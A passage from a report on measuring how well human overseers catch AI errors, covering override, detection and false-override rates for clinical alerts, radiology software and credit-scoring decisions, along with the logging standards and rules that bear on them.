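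In the proposed workflow, the software offers the expert an override button only when the judge gives a medium or low alignment score. If the judge shares the AI system's mistake and gives two high scores, the software records "no override" and asks the expert only to confirm the output before exporting it. The detection rate would then partly measure how many errors the judge had flagged. Tempest-Walters also acknowledges that seeing a low score may itself lead experts to override more often.

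Nobody has yet tested the scheme's claims about whole populations of decisions, such as the claim that its scores reveal where AI-assisted decisions tend to cause harm. Tempest-Walters plans to collect about 500 interactions each from medicine, lending and law, and to test whether the eight fields predict poor alignment almost as well as the full conversation. A comparison with real outcomes would come in the last of three stages. The record of the first recommendation, the override and the final version is the simplest part of the scheme and, for now, the most useful for a benchmark. The eight fields do not include the outcome, the time or the overseer's identity.

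### Data that existing interfaces and rules require

Some clinical software already reports overrides in a standard form. *CDS Hooks*, a standard from the health data organisation HL7, connects electronic health records to outside decision support services, which send advice as "cards". When a clinician responds to a card, her software can send the service a report containing the card's identifier, the time and the outcome, either accepted or overridden. The report also identifies any suggestion she accepted, and it can include a reason for an override as a code, free text or both.

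This would almost be enough to calculate an override rate, but a card the clinician ignores produces no report, partly because she may still act on it later. If clinicians accepted 10 of 100 cards, overrode 30 and ignored 60, the reports alone would give an override rate of 75%. Counting ignored cards as overrides would raise the rate to 90%, and counting them as accepted would lower it to 30%. HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, a working draft of the next version, still has only two outcomes, accepted and overridden.

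In the United States, hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes one criterion, which requires the software to let selected staff export feedback about decision support in a computable format. The export must include the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user's identity, the date and the location.

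A hospital could use these fields to see who overrode what, but not whether the overrides were right. The possible entries for "action taken" will probably depend on each tool's purpose, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), so two tools may use different categories. The requirement also covers only "evidence-based" tools, which ONC's rules distinguish from predictive models such as sepsis risk scores.

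ONC has since cut back its certification rules. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its HTI-5 proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria and taken the "model card" requirements out of the decision support criterion. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria. It still drops the model cards, which gave users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its training data and known risks. It also drops developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026. Neither source lists the feedback export among the removals, so it probably remains, but a hospital planning to rely on it should check the amended criterion.

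Nonalgorithmic also gives an example of what figures on human review can reveal. Medicare is piloting AI-assisted decisions on whether to authorise treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI system approved 62% of requests, and after clinicians reviewed them, the share rose to 84%. If the clinicians kept every approval, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that the system had not, or 58%. But the totals would be the same if, per 100 requests, they had withdrawn five approvals and approved 27 of the other 38, making 32 overrides instead of 22. Only a case-by-case record could distinguish between these possibilities.

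The EU AI Act's broader logging duties will start to apply at the same time as its oversight rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Banks must keep theirs with the documents that EU financial law already requires.

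Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists what a log must contain only for certain remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified a match. A bank could probably comply with a log that showed when its credit model ran and what data it received but omitted the loan officer's decision.

### One alert and one loan

The two invented records below show how a hospital and a bank might fill in the same form. In both cases, a later check found that the software was wrong.

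| Field | Sepsis alert | Loan recommendation | Do the entries match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | All alerts about one patient within 12 hours | One application | No |
| Software | Model 3.2, alert threshold 0.60 | Scorecard 12, cut-off 620 | Yes, if both include the threshold |
| AI output | Risk 0.71, alert at 02:10 on 14 March | Score 604, refuse £10,000 at 10:05 on 14 March | Partly, since an alert calls for attention but a refusal settles the case |
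| Overseer | Night team | Loan officer 17 | Partly |
| Response | No click, and no antibiotics by 08:00 | Approved £8,000 at 11:40 | No |
| Reason | A note in the patient's file mentions recent surgery | Code 14, "credit data wrong" | No |
| Verdict on the output | Wrong, by majority of three experts on 20 April | Wrong, by audit on 2 April | Partly, since the methods differ |
| Outcome | No sepsis within 48 hours | Unknown for two years | No |
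| Holder of the log | Software vendor | Bank | No |

A decision can be defined as an occasion on which an overseer could have changed the result before it took effect. A loan application usually provides one such occasion. A patient provides many, so hospitals would have to agree on a period and count everything within it as one decision. The average patient in Bern had about 1,056 predictions, one every five minutes for 88 hours, and grouping them into 12-hour periods would leave about eight decisions. The 12-hour length is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters more that every hospital uses the same one. Hospitals also need to record periods without an alert, or the figures will leave out every case of sepsis that both the software and the staff missed.

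The night team's silence is harder to classify. The hospital would record that the team missed a wrong alert if it counts silence as acceptance, but that the team caught one if it counts the lack of antibiotics as an override. It may also be that nobody saw the alert. In the Vietnamese pilot, the clinician was more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe tetanus. Noori and colleagues suggest several explanations, including alert fatigue and the possibility that the deterioration was already obvious. If it was obvious, the clinician ignored the alert because she agreed with it. The safest course is to record "no response" as a separate category, note whether the alert appeared on anyone's screen, and publish the override rate with silence counted each way. A bank avoids the problem if no application can proceed until an officer decides.

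The loan officer's response is also ambiguous because he approved £8,000 when the applicant had asked for £10,000. He clearly overrode the refusal, but if the software had recommended lending £10,000, one bank might call the same decision an acceptance and another an override. Clinical records have similar gaps. In *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, Strickland (2021) pointed out that a CDS Hooks report identifies the suggestion a clinician accepted but not the specific follow-up she chose, such as the exact diagnosis within a broad category. Recording both the recommended and the final value would let institutions apply a common rule afterwards, for example that any change of more than 10% in a loan or a dose is an override.

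Reasons for overrides are difficult to compare even when institutions use codes. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, found two US health systems using "Inaccurate allergy" and "Allergy is erroneous" for the same reason. They sort reasons into six domains and 28 subdomains and suggest standard wording for each, but recommend pilot tests with several health systems. The list of override reason codes in the *2022 CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids Implementation Guide* includes "Accept Suggestion", so anyone who counted every entry with an override reason would count some acceptances as overrides.

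A standard list of reasons would make the false override rate more meaningful. Two of the six domains cover recommendations that conflict with a patient's preferences or are not feasible. If a clinician cancels a recommended scan because the patient refuses it, the software and the clinician may both have been right, but without the reason this would look like a false override. Banks would need their own codes, but could map them to a few shared categories, such as "output wrong", "output right but not feasible" and "other". Code lists will change over time, and Tempest-Walters has a sensible rule for this. When one category splits in two, each new category keeps a link to the old one, so analysts can still count earlier and later records together.

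A model's version number does not fully describe the software. In Bern, the number of alarms also depended on a threshold and on a silencing period that grew longer for patients who stayed at high risk. If a bank raises its cut-off from 620 to 640, its software will recommend more refusals even though the scorecard is the same. Each record must therefore include the version of these settings as well as the version of the model.

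The overseer's screen can change too. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw when she overrode a recommendation, including the confidence score. Another contributor, Royce Priem, replied that software must capture at the time what was on the screen and whether the clinician could still intervene, because nobody can reconstruct this later. These are individuals' opinions, not legal guidance, but the practical point is sound. If the loan officer's screen did not show the repaid debt, an auditor who sees the full file will judge him unfairly.

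Outcomes arrive at different times. The hospital in the table knows within two days whether the patient developed sepsis, while the bank may wait two years to learn whether the borrower repaid. The AI Act's minimum retention period is six months, so the bank could delete its log before then, although other laws may require it to keep the log for longer. Each record needs the date of its verdict, and a comparison should use the same follow-up period for all decisions of the same kind. Otherwise, a bank with many recent loans will appear to have fewer defaults.

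Institutions may not hold the necessary logs. CDS Hooks sends its reports to the company that runs the decision support service, and the AI Act requires an organisation to keep logs only if it controls them. Noori and colleagues suggest collecting MedLog records where the hospital's systems call the model, which a hospital can do without the vendor's help. Comparing hospitals would still require vendors to adopt shared interfaces. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 model card facts into their purchase contracts and to keep their own records of overridden alerts and review times. A bank that buys its scores could likewise insist on receiving the version and settings used for each score. Privacy law partly determines who else may see the logs.

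### The smallest common set of fields

Most of the fields in the table help to explain an institution's results. Only four are needed to calculate the override rate (r), the detection rate (h) and the false override rate (f).

| Field | Possible entries | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | One for each reviewed decision, under a published counting rule | r, h and f |
| Overseer's response | Accepted, overridden or no response | r, h and f |
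| Verdict on the AI output | Right, wrong or not checked | h and f |
| Chance of being checked | For example, 1 for every override and 0.1 for accepted outputs | h and f, if the institution checks only a sample |

If the institution checks only a sample, each checked decision gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being checked:

h = (total weight of wrong outputs that overseers overrode)/(total weight of wrong outputs)

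f = (total weight of correct outputs that overseers overrode)/(total weight of correct outputs)

Institution A from the earlier example reviewed 1,000 loan recommendations and overrode 50. It checks all 50 overrides and finds that 40 of the outputs were wrong and 10 were right. It then checks a random tenth of the 950 outputs its officers accepted, and finds six wrong and 89 right. Each accepted output in the sample is given a weight of ten, so these represent 60 wrong outputs and 890 right ones. The detection rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%, and the false override rate is 10 out of 900, or 1.1%. Both match the true rates. Without the weights, the institution would report a detection rate of 40 out of 46, or 87%, and a false override rate of 10 out of 99, or 10%.

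Three more fields would make the results much easier to compare. Recording the AI output would allow separate figures for alerts and missed alerts, or for refusals and approvals. The software version and settings would show when a change in the figures might come from the software. The method and date of the verdict would show whether two institutions had decided what was wrong in the same way.

Existing logs can supply part of this record. CDS Hooks reports contain an identifier and a response for every card that clinicians did not ignore, and US mortgage disclosure data include lenders' decisions on individual applications. These sources all lack a reliable verdict on whether the AI output was right. Institutions have to get that from a separate check, such as expert review or a blind second decision. They can store the verdicts in a separate file and link them to their logs by the decision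 identifier. A hospital could therefore begin with the data its software already exports, without waiting for its vendor to add a field.

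## Measured oversight of clinical decision support

For more than twenty years, hospitals have recorded how doctors respond to software warnings about prescriptions, longer than they have for any AI tool. Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, such as one that alerts a doctor who prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to, rather than from software that learned from data. The figures are therefore mainly historical background, but they show how hard it is to compare hospitals even with very large logs.

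### Medication alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The ranges were wide even within one type of alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
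|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, whereas the highest kappa among the clinical annotators who judged AI decisions in the pilot described earlier was 0.28. One reason for the difference is that the research teams wrote criteria for each type of alert and revised them until everyone agreed. A high kappa therefore shows that people can apply one set of criteria consistently, but another hospital's criteria may be quite different. Two intensive care studies began within about a month of each other in 2016. Reviewers judged 82% of overridden interaction alerts appropriate in one study and none in the other.

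A single institution can produce several figures for how often overrides are appropriate. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) counted 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Clinicians overrode 95.2% of them. The researchers judged 59% of overrides appropriate in a pilot sample and 79.5% in the main sample. The main sample contained similar numbers of alerts from common and rare types, so allergy alerts made up about a quarter of it, although they were less than 1% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often clinicians overrode it raises the main sample's figure to about 87%. The researchers were still developing their criteria during the pilot, which may explain part of the gap between 59% and 87%.

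The Riyadh study also shows that whether an override counts as a mistake depends on how a wrong alert is defined. The researchers assessed separately whether the software had followed its own rules and whether the doctor was right to override it for that patient. Of 307 alerts, 246 followed the rules and 244 were rightly overridden, so at least 183 were both. A hospital that checks only whether the software followed its rules would record these 183 as false overrides, while one that considers the patient would record them as caught errors.

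The doctors' explanations were little help. Doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and about two-thirds of the free-text entries were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC".

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight et al., 2014) comes closer to measuring oversight. It examined kidney-function alerts in 36 primary care practices linked to two US teaching hospitals. Forty prescribers received more than 20 alerts each and overrode 90.5% of them. Reviewers checked a sample of this group's overrides and judged 29.4% appropriate. Per 100 alerts, that is about 27 appropriate overrides, 64 inappropriate ones and 9 accepted alerts that the reviewers did not check.

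If all the accepted alerts were right, the detection rate (h) was 100% and the false override rate (f) was about 87%. If they were all wrong, h was about 74% and f was 100%. In either case, these prescribers caught most of the wrong alerts mainly because they dismissed nearly every alert.

Override rates also depend on how an override is defined. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports an override rate of 59.6% (742 of 1,243 alerts) for an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those 742 cases, the user had said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If these responses count as postponing the decision, the override rate is 7%.

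The software's settings matter at least as much. The Riyadh system produced 87 alerts per 100 medicines ordered, and a doctor who made up an unusual warfarin dose from tablets of different strengths could set off several at once. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that MedGuard, a machine-learning system, raised alerts on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that clinicians accepted 56.55% of those alerts. The difference between an override rate of 43% and one of 95% may come entirely from the software. Some alerts are also faulty, and dismissing them is not a sign of carelessness. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that went off by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record.

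A league table of override rates would therefore mix differences in settings, definitions and clinicians' behaviour. A hospital could also improve its ranking by switching off any alert its doctors ignored, even a useful one.

### The Leapfrog test

The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit that rates hospitals, tests prescribing software on fictional patients so that differences between real patients do not affect the results. Hospital staff enter orders for these patients, including many deliberately unsafe ones, such as penicillin for someone with a recorded penicillin allergy. They then report which warnings appeared.

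Classen, Holmgren and colleagues analysed results from more than 2,300 hospitals in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (2020). The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018 hospitals scored 85.6% on basic checks, such as allergy checks, and 46.1% on more advanced ones, such as those that depend on laboratory results.

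The Leapfrog test measures the software's warnings, not how clinicians respond to them. The person entering the test orders isn't treating anyone and doesn't have to decide whether to heed a warning, so a hospital could get a perfect score even if its doctors dismissed every warning they saw. The test measures how often the software fails to warn about an unsafe order, which is part of the AI error rate (e), but it doesn't measure h, f or r.

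A hospital could adapt the design to test oversight by removing some warnings and adding some false ones. Prescribers would work through the same fictional patients without knowing which orders were unsafe, and their responses would give both h and f.

### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Researchers know much more about the alerts that sepsis software raises than about what clinicians do with them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a widely available model on past hospital records. Sepsis occurred in 14.5% of the hospital stays in which the model raised an alert, and only about 4% of individual predictions above the alert threshold were correct. The error rate for alerts, e, was therefore about 86% when counted by hospital stay and 96% when counted by prediction. A perfect overseer would have a very high override rate on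 either count, so clinicians who dismiss 90% of sepsis alerts may be overseeing the model well.

The problem occurs at more than one hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, alerts were most frequent just after admission at every site. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those left would still have been false. The study tested the model but did not measure how clinicians responded.

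*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of emergency-department sepsis alerts, only three of which assessed more than diagnostic accuracy. One followed the TREWS system in routine care at several centres. Another, a single-centre randomised trial in Thailand, found that 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. This difference suggests that staff acted on correct alerts, but the trial doesn't show how often they gave antibiotics to patients with false alerts, so it yields neither h nor f.

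Records of alert responses can look reassuring without measuring oversight. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)* reports that a maternity unit using rule-based deterioration alerts logged 2,643 of them over two years, and that nurses acknowledged more than 99%. The most common response, at 52%, was that a doctor already knew and treatment was under way. Nurses who chose it may have agreed with the alert or clicked the quickest option to close it. Even the override rate is unclear, because none of the listed responses means "this alert is wrong".

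### Radiologists and AI across several sites

Radiology offers better data because radiologists write a report on every scan, including those on which the AI system found nothing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied software that looks for blood clots in the lungs at eight sites of one US health system. While the software was in use, radiologists read 62,915 scans and disagreed with it on 3.3%. They rejected about 16% of its flags but diagnosed a clot in only about 2% of the scans it had not flagged. The overall 3.3% rate conceals this difference because the software flagged only about one scan in ten.

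Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The study had no independent verdict on each scan, so it gives r in each direction but not e, h or f.

Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which gives some evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right about the first. After a radiologist had rejected a flag, the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot on 65.4% of the repeat scans and that there was one on 30.8%. This evidence is limited because fewer than 4% of all patients were scanned again, doctors chose them for medical reasons, and a clot could have formed or dissolved between the scans.

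Radiologists may not have been reviewing the AI output at all. They had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived, and the typical radiologist pointed the cursor at the software's key image for only about a third of alerts. The quarter of radiologists who did this least (8% of alerts) and the quarter who did it most (45%) both accepted about 81% of flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the software while the second examined its output critically, a difference that can't be seen in their override rates.

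*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) compared how agreement changed at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the United Kingdom. In a simulation, four readers at each trust each reviewed AI findings on 180 past chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed at about 72% at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 71% to 83%, based on the statistical model.

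The first trust's readers were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time, while the second trust's were trainee radiologists who fitted the sessions around clinical duties. The study has no verdicts on the AI findings, so the rise could reflect either automation bias or justified trust. No individual reader's change crossed the study's warning limits. Readers had to reject the whole output if they disagreed with any finding, so software that reported more findings would tend to have a higher override rate. The study reports only r.

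The nearest thing to a working benchmark is Assess-AI, a registry that lets US radiology sites compare their results with national figures. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that sites submit details of each scan, the AI result, patient demographics and the radiologist's report. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding (for example, whether there was bleeding in the brain) from the report. The registry then calculates how often this finding matches the AI result.

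According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025), each site can see how often its radiologists and software agree, alongside the national rate for the same software and use, with a 95% confidence interval. It can also list the scans on which they disagreed, which makes it easy to choose cases for expert review. Other organisations cannot see the site's figures.

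For yes-or-no findings, the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, provided the radiologist saw the AI output. But the language model's mistakes can distort it. If radiologists really disagreed with the AI system on 3.3% of scans and the language model misread 1% of reports at random, the registry would show a disagreement rate of about 4.2%.

A deeper limitation is that Assess-AI uses the radiologist's report as a substitute for the truth. This is a practical way to monitor software, but it treats the radiologist as right by definition. Accepting a false flag looks like confirming a correct one, and rejecting a correct flag looks like catching an error. By this standard, every site would have a detection rate of 100% and a false override rate of zero. To measure oversight, the registry would need an independent verdict on at least a sample of scans, including some on which the radiologist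 and the software agreed.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments with planted errors show whether clinicians were right to accept or override a recommendation. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, provide the most complete figures. They showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional patients each, with an AI diagnosis and recommendation that was wrong in 11 cases. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less on average, but still accepted 374 of 748. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, and the overall override rate was 34%.

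The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Among recorded answers, the detection rate would be 46% rather than 50% if all 50 missing answers were for wrong recommendations, and the false override rate would be 10% rather than 16% if all were for correct ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI system had rated each mammogram. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the right answer for 19.8% of images and very experienced readers for 45.5%. When it was right, the figures were 79.7% and 82.3%. A reader who rejected a wrong rating could still choose another wrong one, so readers may have detected wrong ratings more often than they gave the right answer.

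*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared how often doctors made the same mistakes as an AI system with and without seeing its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the suggestions were randomly shown or hidden. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in an adjusted 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. Most of the errors that doctors missed may therefore have come from difficult cases rather than deference to the AI system. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance (P = 0.09).

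| Experiment | AI error rate (e) | Detection rate (h) | False override rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | 16% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 30% after the first ten | At least 20% | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 30% after the first ten | At least 46% | 18% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, suggestions visible | Not set in advance | About 44% | Not reported |

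Applying these rates to a hospital would be risky because more than half the advice in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment was wrong, and participants learned after each case whether they had responded correctly. If clinicians kept the same h and f with software that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would catch 25 of the 50 errors in every 1,000 recommendations and reject about 156 correct ones. In practice, both rates would probably fall when errors were rare.

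Other trials measure the harm from wrong advice without counting overrides. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained planted errors for three of the six. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, even though all the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training.

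The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial sets e at 50% for one group, but a reasoning score can't be converted into h or f. About 30% of participants didn't consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some participants with good scores may never have seen the errors.

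How software presents advice can also change the result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. A hospital that showed clinicians this information might rank above one that did not, even if its clinicians were no better at spotting errors unaided. That ranking would be fair if the benchmark compared whole oversight arrangements, but misleading if it claimed to compare clinicians.

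Experience with a faulty system may not be enough to correct overreliance. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictional patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that the labels were meaningless, but the physicians struggled to learn this. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will discover a persistent error from patients' outcomes.

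### What a hospital could report today

For medication alerts, a hospital could publish the number of alerts per 100 orders, the override rate for each alert type, and its definition of an override. If pharmacists reviewed a sample of both accepted and overridden alerts, the hospital could also report h and f. For sepsis alerts, it could report dismissed, accepted and unanswered alerts separately, and test its clinicians on past cases with known answers, much as PERFORMS tests mammogram readers.

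Radiology departments could do the most with the data they already have. The example below scales the agreement figures from the lung-clot study to 10,000 scans and uses invented expert verdicts. Experts who can't see the AI result or the original report read all 330 scans on which the radiologist and the software disagreed. They also read one in five of the scans on which the radiologist accepted the software's flag and one in 20 of the scans that both considered clear, for a total of 947 scans.

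| Per 10,000 scans | AI flagged a clot | AI flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 890 | 8,780 |
| Outputs overridden | 170 | 160 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 130 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, estimated from the sample | 30 | 40 |
| Override rate (r) | 16% | 1.8% |
| AI error rate (e) | 15% | 1.6% |
| Detection rate (h) | 81% | 71% |
| False override rate (f) | 4.4% | 0.7% |

The 71% detection rate is the weakest figure. It is based on two missed clots, each counted as 20, among the 439 sampled scans that both the radiologist and the software had considered clear. The rate would have been 83% with one missed clot and 63% with three. The hospital could publish that uncertainty with the result, combine several years of data, or have experts read one in five of all the scans that both considered clear, which would mean about 1,300 more readings.

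## Measured oversight of automated credit decisions

A bank can count overrides more easily than a hospital can, because a loan application ends in a recorded approval or refusal. It is harder to judge whether an override was correct, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its evidence about overrides therefore comes almost entirely from loans that officers approved after the software recommended refusal.

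### Low-side and high-side overrides

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, and the bank chooses a cut-off below which its software recommends refusal. The cut-off is a business decision. If a bank earns £600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £3,400 on one that defaults, it breaks even when 15% of borrowers default, so it would set the cut-off at the score where it expects 15% to default, say 620. A bank that loses less on each default could use the same scoring system with a lower cut-off.

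The loan officer sees the score, the recommendation and the rest of the file. In a low-side override, the officer approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and in a high-side override, the officer refuses one who scored at or above it. The table shows invented figures for one month at one bank.

| | Score below 620 | Score 620 or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 (low-side overrides) | 665 | 725 |
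| Refused | 240 | 35 (high-side overrides) | 275 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A bank could publish any of six percentages as its override rate. The 60 low-side overrides are 20% of applicants below the cut-off, 6% of all applicants and 8% of approved loans. The 35 high-side overrides are 5% of applicants at or above the cut-off, 3.5% of all applicants and 13% of refusals.

Low-side overrides as a share of approved loans show a risk manager how much of the bank's lending depends on officers' judgement. For measuring oversight, the number of recommendations of the same kind is a better denominator. Suppose a second bank has 100 applicants below the cut-off and 900 above it, and its officers approve 20 of the 100. They override recommended refusals at the same rate as officers at the first bank, but their low-side overrides are only 2% of all applicants. A league table based on all applicants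 would make them look three times as deferential as the first bank's officers.

### What repayment shows

If 9 of the 60 low-side borrowers default, the default rate is 15% and the bank breaks even on them. To find out whether its officers chose well, the bank also needs to know how many defaults the score predicted for these borrowers. If it predicted 22%, or about 13 defaults, the officers seem to have picked better risks than the score could. But with only 60 loans, the true default rate could be from about 8% to 26%, and the officers may just have been lucky. If the rate were the same 15% among 600 loans, the range would shrink to about 12–18%, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

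The bank can also compare low-side borrowers with those who scored just above the cut-off. It has made plenty of loans to the second group, so it doesn't have to rely on predictions about people it rarely lends to. If 14% of borrowers who scored between 620 and 640 default, the low-side borrowers are nearly as good a risk.

Repayment data is most informative when the bank splits it by the officer's reason for approving the loan. If, for example, 6% of borrowers default when the reason was "credit data wrong" and 25% when it was "long-standing customer", the bank should correct its data and stop approving people for their loyalty. It also needs to record any change in terms, because an officer who lends £8,000 instead of £10,000, or asks for a guarantor, may have reduced the risk of default without being any better at judging applicants.

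The bank has no such evidence about the 35 high-side overrides because it declined those applicants and never saw whether they would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. Credit bureau data might show that some of them borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but only if another lender accepted them, and the terms may have been different.

A bank's loss records give loan officers a reason to be cautious. They show a loss when an officer approves someone below the cut-off who then defaults, but not when he refuses someone who would have repaid. A bank that judged its officers only by defaults among applicants they approved below the cut-off would encourage them to refuse more people.

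One remedy is to approve a random fifth of the applicants officers want to refuse despite a good score, excluding suspected fraud. This should cost less than randomly approving people below the cut-off, because these applicants' scores already indicate acceptable risk. If they repay as well as other borrowers with the same scores, the officers' refusals were not identifying riskier applicants.

### What US supervisors asked banks to track

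The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, asked for some of this analysis in 1997. Its *Credit Scoring Models* told bank managers that they must review tracking reports, "including the performance of overrides". It also said that examiners had found banks using their models inconsistently, and gave "excessive overrides" as an example.

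In their joint guidance, SR 11-7, the OCC and the Federal Reserve described overrides as an indication that a model had limitations or was not performing as intended (OCC, 2011). They expected banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved performance, this was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

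Replacing a credit model because its override rate is high is sensible when officers keep correcting the same fault, but a high rate can also mean that they are overriding a good model badly. Even successful overrides don't always call for a new model, since an officer may learn something from a phone call that no model would receive. Some banks choose to set tolerances for override rates, but the 2011 guidance gave no figure for a high rate.

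In *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April, the OCC rescinded both documents. The replacement, SR 26-2, does not discuss overrides. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists override analysis among the topics the agencies dropped. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

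SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI. If a bank uses a language model to read applications and recommend decisions, its general risk management has to cover that system. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems.

Banks can keep tracking overrides, and many have a commercial reason to. But *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how US supervisors police discrimination in lending, warns that discretionary supervision can change quickly from one administration to the next. A benchmark that depended on examiners asking for override reports would face the same risk. It would also have needed the banks' consent to publish, since the reports were internal documents.

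### Mortgage lenders and automated recommendations

Mortgages are an exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires many US lenders to report individual applications. About half of mortgage lenders report under it, and they make around 90% of mortgage loans, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024). Since 2018 the larger lenders have also had to report credit scores, debt relative to income, loan size relative to the property's value, and the recommendation of any automated underwriting system they used.

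*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential version of these data to study nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. It covers three automated systems belonging to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and to the Federal Housing Administration, a government insurer. The systems assess an application's risk and check whether it meets the rules of a loan programme, without using race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender makes the final decision.

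Lenders refused about 7% of the applications that the software recommended accepting (high-side overrides) and approved about 40% of those it recommended rejecting (low-side overrides). High-side overrides were still more numerous because the software recommended accepting 94% of applications. In every 10,000 applications, there were about 660 high-side overrides and 240 low-side ones.

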